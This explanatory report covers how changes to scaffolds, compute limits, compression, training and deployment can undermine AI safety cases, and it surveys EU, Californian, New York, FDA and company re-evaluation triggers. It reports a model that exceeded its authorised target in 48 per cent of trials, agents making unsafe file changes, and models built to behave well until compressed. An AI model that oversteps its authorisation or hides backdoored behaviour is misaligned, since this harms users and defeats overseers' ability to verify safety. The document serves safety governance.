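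These small averages do not contradict the results for GLM-5.3. Gringras mostly tested answers to questions, while Feng and colleagues tested actions with real effects inside a test computer. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. On the flattery test, the question-splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

A system's harm rate may also fall because it does less of everything. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), moving GPT-5.3 Codex to another scaffold cut its rate of unsafe file changes from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent, but in the new scaffold it rarely made the harmless changes either. The harmless twins in Feng and colleagues' test are useful for detecting this.

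### One model on two scaffolds

The cleanest comparison of scaffolds comes from September 2026, when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter scaffold.

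With the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains at equal settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
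|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A test result therefore applies to a model together with its scaffold. If a safety case claimed that Astra could not solve most of these games at low effort, the standard test would support the claim, but a test of the same weights with a different scaffold would refute it. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Feng and colleagues avoided some model and scaffold pairings because the scaffold would have discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

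People can also credit the model with an improvement that came from the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard scaffold. With that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. An owner who replaces the model and the scaffold together will have the same trouble telling which one changed the result.

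The two scores don't measure how dangerous Astra is. The games contain no harmful requests, and winning one does not show that a model can attack a computer network or that it would agree to try. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations. The scores also don't show that a scaffold usually matters this much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three coding scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold altered about as many results as rerunning the same one. But OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the alternative with one model and 14 points better with another.

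Context management probably matters most when a task is long enough for the model to lose earlier information. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed how a scaffold shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. The model solved more programming problems with the changed scaffold when it had little room for earlier text. When it had plenty of room, the two scaffolds produced similar results on two of the three tests. The owner of a safety case should therefore be most suspicious of a test scaffold that removes information the model would have in use.

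A scaffold that nobody has built yet can also undo a claim that a model is unable to do something. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote a scaffold for a weaker one and raised the weaker model's score on tests about other people's beliefs by 0.423, to 0.912 out of 1. The gains were smaller for models that already did well. If outsiders can build their own scaffolds around a model, its developer cannot assume it has tested the best one.

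### More computing at run time

A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them. The usual limit is a number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of raising this limit in *More compute, more capability*, using hacking exercises rated by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about two hours. With 50 million, they achieved the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours.

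Suppose a company's safety case claims that its AI assistant can't reliably complete attacks that would take an expert more than four hours, and cites a test limited to 2.5 million tokens. If the company raises the limit twentyfold, to 50 million, the claim is probably false. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 per cent of the tasks it studied were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so cost is not a major obstacle.

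These estimates also depend on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the models in the hacking tests learned whether each attempt had succeeded. A real attacker often gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or does not. The extra computing may achieve little in other fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when the agent can check its own work.

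Extra computing may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), it raised success on a test of offensive hacking but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating attacks. Those are only two tests, but a safety case should not rely on the same increase in computing helping both sides equally.

### Compression and altered safeguards

Compression, or quantisation, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests one form of it, which compresses the model's working record of the text it has already processed. The table gives the percentage of 320 harmful requests that three models refused:

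| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |

Moderate compression barely changed the averages, while compression to 2 bits caused a collapse. Individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B answered 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before compression and refused about 16 that it had answered. If the safety case lists particular requests that the model must never answer, the owner has to test those requests after compression, not just compare the totals.

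Compressing the weights themselves also gives mixed results. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit of 66 compressed models in which no compression method was consistently the safest. It also cites attacks in which someone prepares a model to behave well until a user compresses it.

Harm requires both the model and the filter to fail, so the arithmetic for safeguards resembles an AND gate in a nuclear fault tree. Suppose the assistant's model would answer 5 per cent of harmful requests and the filter misses 9.2 per cent of those. If the failures are independent, 0.46 per cent get through. If retraining raises the filter's miss rate to 17.1 per cent, the WildGuard figure, 0.86 per cent get through. If the company also trains the model on the data used to retrain the filter, and the model's failure rate doubles to 10 per cent, 1.7 per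 cent get through, nearly four times the original share. The training data would then be a common cause of both failures, like the bad batch of grease in two pumps.

### Wider access and silent updates

Wider access can undo a safety case even if the software doesn't change. Suppose one in 100,000 of the invented assistant's answers is seriously harmful. The 200 engineers, making 50 requests a day each, would see one about every ten days. If 100,000 customers each made ten requests a day, they would see about ten a day. The real number would probably be higher, since some customers may try to misuse the assistant and the engineers' requests are poor evidence of what customers will ask.

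The owner knows about this change in advance, as it does about any change it makes itself to training, tools, computing limits or the filter. Someone in the company has to approve it, just as an engineer must approve a modification at a nuclear plant, so a checklist can catch it. But nobody could have predicted its effect on safety from the release notes. One scaffold nearly tripled GLM-5.3's harm rate, while another left Kimi-K3 almost unaffected.

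Other changes resemble Johanson and Holmberg's hidden events at a nuclear plant, such as a standby pump that develops a fault between tests. An attacker may add an entry to the assistant's memory, engineers may gradually start to use the assistant on live systems, or an outside tool may begin to return different content. The owner has to inspect the memory, the logs and the assistant's actions to detect these changes.

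An unannounced update by the supplier is the hardest change to classify, because only the supplier can see it. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may alter without notice. Such an update could include new training, compression or different safeguards under the same product name, and it could strengthen some safety claims while weakening others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the company's own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If a supplier replaced Sol with Astra without notice, the behaviour claim might become stronger, while the inability claim might no longer be supported because it rested on tests of a less capable model.

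## What do laws and company policies require when an AI model changes?

At the end of 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to redo its safety case after every change to a model. Most require action only when a change is "substantial" or "material", and the developer usually makes that judgement first. Under American rules for medical devices, a manufacturer can agree with the regulator in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. The leading AI companies also have their own policies on when to reassess a model.

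All of these rules depend on re-evaluation triggers, conditions stated in advance that oblige the owner of a safety case to reassess it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the models but not the systems that other companies build from them.

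A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case.

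The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter's examples include:

- One of the conditions described in the report has come about.
- Further training, additional tools or more computing at run time have materially changed the model's capabilities or behaviour.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way.
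- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The list covers most of the changes to the invented coding assistant in the previous section, including several that don't alter the model's weights. For example, the twentyfold rise in its token limit would almost certainly count as material.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it must do so within a "reasonable" time of learning of the problem. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

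A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model meets the chapter's test for being as safe as one that has already passed assessment.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines in its safety framework. These triggers may be based on elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, the number of users or the tools available to the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework must set them out before the model's release.

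The code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions. The AI Office does not approve updates beforehand, and it might learn of the disagreement only if it examined both models.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

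A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by documenting planned changes in advance. Suppose a provider plans to retrain its recruitment program each year on recent applications. If the documents for the first assessment describe the retraining and the expected change in performance, an update that follows the plan is not a substantial modification. But selling the program as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment. The Act makes the exemption for planned changes explicit for systems that continue to learn after release.

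This rule did not yet apply to anyone at the end of 2026. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵, and a company that fine-tuned the model on its own code with 10²¹ operations would use one ten-thousandth of that. The limit is meant to decide who counts as a provider, and it has the advantage of being measurable. It is a poor guide to whether the model is still safe, because the fine-tuning experiments described earlier weakened some models' refusals with small data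 sets.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

| Trigger | Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|---|
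| Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Before or at release | Publish a transparency report. A large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks |
| A year has passed | At least yearly | A large developer reviews its safety framework and updates it as appropriate |
| A material change to that framework | 30 days | A large developer publishes the new version and its reasons |
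| Internal use of frontier models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk |
| A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report the incident to the authorities |

The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report. This gives the developer a lot of freedom to choose the trigger, but the choice is public, and the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A developer that chose "any change to the weights" would have to publish reports constantly, so most have a reason to choose a less strict trigger.

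New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Both laws require a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, with the same wording and deadline, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

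New York could still end up stricter. Its law creates an office with rule-making power in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and that office might define "substantial modification" more precisely. Both states' laws require a published report, but neither requires a regulator's approval before the modified model goes on sale.

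### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they reach the market. By default, a manufacturer must make a new submission if a software change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This is a heavy burden for manufacturers that want to retrain a model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain approval for a set of future changes along with the device.

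The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Like the December 2024 version (FDA, 2024), it recommends a plan in three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

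Suppose a company makes a program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows retraining on images from those scanners. The protocol requires a test on new images not used in training, and the update passes only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs that the program finds) lies entirely above 90 per cent.

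The retrained program finds 920 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, or 92 per cent. The interval runs from about 90.3 to 93.7 per cent, so the maker can release the update without asking the FDA again. If the program had found 276 of only 300 collapsed lungs, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 88.9 to 95.1 per cent, so the update would fail. A careful protocol would also limit false alarms and check groups of patients separately, since a good average can hide poor results for children or for one make of scanner.

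A plan can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use this one to turn the program into a lung cancer detector. The plan also would not cover a switch to a training method that the protocol leaves out. The maker would have to evaluate that change under the ordinary rules, which may mean a new submission. This boundary resembles the one between PRA maintenance and a PRA upgrade.

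Under this arrangement, the manufacturer needs only a test that would reveal a bad result from retraining, and the FDA judges that test beforehand. Nobody has to predict what retraining will do. Such a test is easier to design for an X-ray program with one task and a known right answer than for a coding assistant, which engineers can ask for almost anything. A plan might still work for a narrow change to the assistant, such as retraining its filter, because the company can measure how many harmful requests get through.

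### What the companies promise

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in an early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three specified when to test for dangerous capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The details have changed considerably since then.

Several early company policies tied testing to increases in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it. According to a summary of the original *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase.

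Anthropic's time limit was originally three months. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this to six months of accumulated improvements, saying that the shorter interval made teams test often instead of testing well. The company had also just finished one round of tests three days late, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy no longer uses compute to trigger reports. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest public report may be about seven months out of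 date just before the next one comes out.

Anthropic promises a separate analysis, without waiting for its next Risk Report, when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The condition for released models concerns only capability, so a new version that refused fewer harmful requests but was no more capable would not meet it. However, Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as the Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy changes.

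Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case in places. Its misalignment section makes eight numbered claims with supporting arguments, including that the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. One limitation it lists is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which makes it fair to ask why the policy dropped its compute trigger.

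Google DeepMind tests its models for critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It sets an alert threshold below each level to give warning before a model reaches it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company as saying that when a model reaches an alert threshold, the appropriate governance bodies review and approve a response plan. The company's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before a model's first external release, and another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This replaces the sixfold and three-month intervals with a judgement about the model's capabilities and performance.

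The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also moved away from a fixed multiple. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. It also covers significant changes in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, that make OpenAI's earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. A minor update falls under the framework if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

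The framework has two main thresholds. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its legal duties, and called the first framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The second document covers models in external use and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

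### A safety case before training continues

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed an earlier trigger, requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would address risks that arise during training, since developers now train models by letting them work with tools. A capable model could do damage at that stage, months before anyone writes a transparency report about it.

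The idea resembles the nuclear maintenance rule, but a pump doesn't change while the crew waits for an assessment, whereas training changes a model every minute. A safety case based on Monday's tests would have to cover every version of the model up to the next stopping point, with enough margin for whatever it learned in between. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on how far apart the stopping points were and who approved the safety case. If the developer approved its own case, the requirement might add little to OpenAI's existing promise of safeguards at the Critical level.

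### One update under all the rules

Suppose the outside supplier of the invented coding assistant is a large developer that has signed the EU code and sells its model in California and New York. Four months after its last report, the developer releases an update. It has trained the model for three more weeks on programming tasks, given the model access to email and raised the limit on each task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The extra training used 2 per cent as much computing as the original training. In tests with the old token limit, the new version is hardly more capable than the old one.

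The table shows what each rule would require. For the three company policies, it assumes that the supplier had adopted the same policy.

| Rule or policy | Main kind of trigger | Does the update require action? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Events and material changes, plus elapsed time | Almost certainly. The supplier must finish a full assessment and update its Model Report before release |
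| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Size and nature of the change | No, because a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 | Size of the change | Only if the supplier's own criteria class it as a substantial modification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Size of the change | As in California, for releases from 1 January 2027 |
| FDA plan | Size and nature of the change | No, because the assistant is not a medical device |
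| Anthropic's policy | Elapsed time and measured capability | Not immediately, on these test results. The next Risk Report is due within two months |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Measured capability | Probably not, on these test results |
| OpenAI's framework | Measured capability and changes in deployment | Probably, because email access and the higher limit may put the model outside the earlier reports |

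The "not" answers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on tests with the old token limit. If the supplier repeated the tests with 50 million tokens, it might well find a large gain, and both policies would then require an assessment. The EU code covers the update most reliably because it lists extra tools and extra computing as reasons to reassess.

### What each kind of trigger misses

A deadline based on elapsed time works even if nobody has noticed a change, so it can catch slow drift in how people use a model or an error that has been in the safety case from the start. But a change made just after a report may not be covered until the next one, a full interval later. With reports every six months and changes at random times, the average wait is three months. That is much shorter than the two refuelling cycles allowed for some nuclear PRAs, but an AI developer can replace its whole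 product in three months.

Triggers based on the size of a change can miss a series of small changes if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each update raises effective compute by 10 per cent. Measured from the last full test, OpenAI's original rule would have required new tests after the eighth update, Anthropic's fourfold rule after the fifteenth and Google DeepMind's sixfold rule after the nineteenth. Measured from the previous update, the increase would never reach any of these limits. Effective compute also doesn't capture changes that involve no training. For instance, switching the scaffold nearly tripled GLM-5.3's harm rate but added no effective compute.

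Measured capability is more closely related to the danger, but the result depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra's scores with two scaffolds, described in the previous section, show how much a test can understate capability. Some thresholds are also very hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met, for example, if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

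In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data, so missing information alone does not explain the disagreement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing from around the same time that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately.

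On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. It is then unclear whether Anthropic must obtain an external review, which the policy requires when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold.

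Crossing the threshold also doesn't automatically stop a release. The policy's firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, although Anthropic may pause at any time. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

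Event triggers can catch problems that no test anticipated, such as a new kind of attack. But they usually work only after the harm, or something close to it, has happened, and someone must notice it and connect it to the model. An event may also lead only to a report, as in California, where developers have 15 days to tell the state about an incident. Under the EU code, by contrast, a serious incident can oblige a developer to reopen its risk assessment, even if the incident involved another company's model.

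The employer of the 200 engineers sees only the events that its supplier reveals. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation current for companies that build on those models, but it sets no fixed notice period before an update. If the employer wants to retest its assistant before the new version arrives, it needs a contract that gives it that right, or it has to pay for a version of the model that the supplier agrees not to change.

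## How can an AI safety case be updated as the system changes?

The owner of a safety case can keep it current by tracing each change through the argument, finding the claims the change weakens, and repairing them before the changed system goes into use. Safety engineers worked out this method for systems such as nuclear reactors more than twenty years ago. Researchers have since added software that checks the argument automatically, and measurements for detecting when a claim may have become false. These additions have had little testing on AI. One group demonstrated its proposal on a template, and another's case study did not involve an update.

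### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid set out the method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* in 2001, after discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. The engineers had trouble updating safety cases because the long text documents made it hard to see which claims depended on which facts. Many also left out the assumptions behind a claim.

Kelly and McDermid therefore draw the safety case as a diagram. The safety requirement is at the top, the claims that support it come below, and the evidence is at the bottom. Assumptions, operating limits and other context sit beside the claims that rely on them. When something changes, the engineer takes five steps:

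1. Recognise that the change could affect the safety case.
2. Mark the requirement, evidence or context that it contradicts.
3. Follow the links in the diagram to every claim that the change might weaken.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Work down from the highest damaged claim until evidence supports every claim again.

A repair can damage another part of the argument, so the engineer has to assess it in the same way as the original change.

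If a piece of evidence fails, every claim above it that relies on it is in doubt. A false assumption usually affects more claims, because it applies to the claim beside it and to all the claims below that one, so a false assumption near the top can put most of the diagram in doubt.

Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer that must respond within five seconds when a reactor needs to shut down. An analysis of the code gave a worst response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool, the analysis no longer counts, but the tests still support the five-second claim with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers can accept a weaker argument for a while, or correct the tool and run it again. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they change that figure and keep the five-second claim.

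Kelly and McDermid recommend building in both such margins and independent kinds of evidence, so that a safety case still holds after some changes. Buhl and colleagues include one in their sketch of an AI safety case, but an AI system can use up its margin very quickly, as AISI's hacking tests with a higher token limit showed.

The tracing rules are deliberately pessimistic and mark everything a change could affect. An engineer then decides which items it does affect, and should write down the reason for each "no impact" decision. A missing reason caused trouble at one nuclear plant, where NRC staff could not tell why the owner had left four diesel failures out of its data.

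The first step is the hardest to do reliably. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to it, but a driver who hears it too often may start to cancel it without thinking. The assumption then fails even though the train hasn't changed. Similarly, an engineer who has approved a thousand harmless commands from an AI assistant may well approve the next one without thinking.

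### What it costs to trace every change

Jaradat and Bate point out in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that safety cases are expensive to produce and that even a seemingly minor change can have a major effect on one. Software could reduce the work of updating them. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020, nearly all with some tool support, but found that industry still updated safety cases by hand.

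Most of the 26 approaches flagged parts of the safety case that a change had not affected. Fifteen found only the items that a change touched directly. Only two estimated how much a change mattered, and one worked only for hardware failure rates. None could handle a changed assumption about the system's surroundings, so an engineer had to recheck everything that depended on it. This is a serious gap for AI systems because new users and new uses are changes of this kind.

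Cârlan and colleagues also cite an estimate that changing one line of aircraft software costs about $1 million and takes a year. The figure comes from a company's website and applies to certified aviation software, so it is a poor guide to what an AI developer would pay. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers who already manage risk well would pay mainly for documentation, and that templates could reduce this cost.

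Owners can also save money by matching the effort to the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other physical machines, recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. A minor change may then need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the machine's physical capabilities or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. This is sensible, but the savings depend on classifying the change correctly, and the owner has the same incentive to call it minor as a nuclear plant's operator has to classify a PRA upgrade as maintenance.

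There is little evidence on whether keeping a safety case up to date makes a system safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write that supporters have justified safety cases in general with theory and "plausible, common-sense arguments". The argument for tracing changes is similar. It is hard to see how an owner could keep a safety argument valid without tracing changes, but nobody seems to have measured how many accidents this prevents.

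### Measurements that cast doubt on a claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that, in principle, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. However, traditional safety cases change little once a system is in service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the reasoning behind this, which is that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs correcting after the system enters service. That standard may be fair for a design that doesn't change, but an AI product can change every few weeks.

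Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed looking for problems in advance. They call a safety case dynamic if its owner keeps reassessing it using evidence from operation. Their life cycle has four stages. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), these include identifying sources of uncertainty and analysing operating data to update confidence in the claims.

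The proposal included an example from aviation, but Cârlan and colleagues found that it came with no tool and didn't explain how to apply it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) later filled in some of the detail. It connects measurements to the risk model behind the safety case and uses them to revise the estimated risk, with an aircraft that taxis by itself as the example.

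A measurement used in this way is called a safety performance indicator. It is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires these indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

Suppose the safety case for the invented coding assistant claims that its filter misses at most 10 per cent of the harmful requests that the model would answer. The company tests the filter every month with new prompts, using the miss rate as an indicator. If the rate rises to 17 per cent, the claim is in doubt and, under Kelly and McDermid's rules, so are the claims above it in the diagram. The company must then show that those higher claims still hold, or repair the filter.

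An indicator can miss a rise in harm if it counts events that are too rare. The assistant answers 10,000 requests a day, and reviewers might read a random sample of 500 answers a week. If the rate of seriously harmful answers rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, there will be about one a day. But a week's sample has only a 5 per cent chance of containing one, so the reviewers would take about 20 weeks on average to see the first. The company would do better to count a more common event that tends to precede the harm, such as attempts to open files outside the engineer's project.

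One way to choose indicators is to start from defeaters, the reasons why a claim might be false. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes an approach by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which engineers challenge each claim, work out what evidence would count against it and monitor for that evidence. This should help keep a company from choosing indicators just because the data are easy to collect, but it can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

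### Arguments that a computer can check

Carmen Cârlan, the review's first author, and a different group of colleagues applied these ideas to advanced AI in 2024. They proposed the Dynamic Safety Case Management System, which Lee and colleagues describe as a way to partly automate revisions to a safety case so that its claims match the current state of the system. It combines safety performance indicators with safety arguments that software can check against the engineering records they rely on.

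For the coding assistant, the safety case might state that the model has no tool that runs code, and link this statement to a check on the product's configuration file. The check fails as soon as someone adds such a tool to the file. This kind of check can catch changes that appear in the company's records, while an indicator may also catch unrecorded ones.

The review of 26 approaches rated an earlier version, Checkable Safety Cases, very highly. Checkable Safety Cases followed the effects of a change through the whole argument, raised no false alarms and gave guidance on updates. However, two of the review's three authors had helped to develop it, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

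The 2024 proposal's demonstration used a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans and colleagues, presents such a template. It starts with risk models, which describe how an attack could happen, and derives test tasks from them. It then defines the test conditions and connects the results to the claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Because a developer has to fill in the details for a real system, a demonstration on a template can show that claims and measurements fit together, but not how many false alarms a working product would produce or whether real alarms would come in time.

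Software can raise an alert, but people have to decide how to respond. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, AISI's Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide the work between a writer, a red team (reviewers who try to find faults) and a decision-maker. The red team and the decision-maker can each reject the safety case and send it back to the writer.

This takes time, and an alert may come in the middle of the night. Lee and colleagues describe a type of claim that suits this situation, which is that a system is safe only within tested limits and will stop, reduce its functions or hand over to a person if it leaves them. The coding assistant could switch off a tool automatically when an indicator passes its threshold, and the decision-maker could choose the next morning whether to restore it.

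A safety case can also pass every automatic check after one of its assumptions has failed. Suppose the safety case assumes that engineers use the assistant's code only on test systems, but they start copying it straight onto live systems. The configuration file has not changed and all the links still work, so the checks pass. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) warn in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that an assumption that is valid in one context may be invalid in another.

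The best response is to measure the assumption directly where possible, for example by counting how often the assistant's code reaches a live system. Some assumptions are hard to measure, such as whether engineers read code carefully before they run it. Someone has to check those in person at regular intervals, even when every indicator looks normal.

### The continuous-evolution pattern

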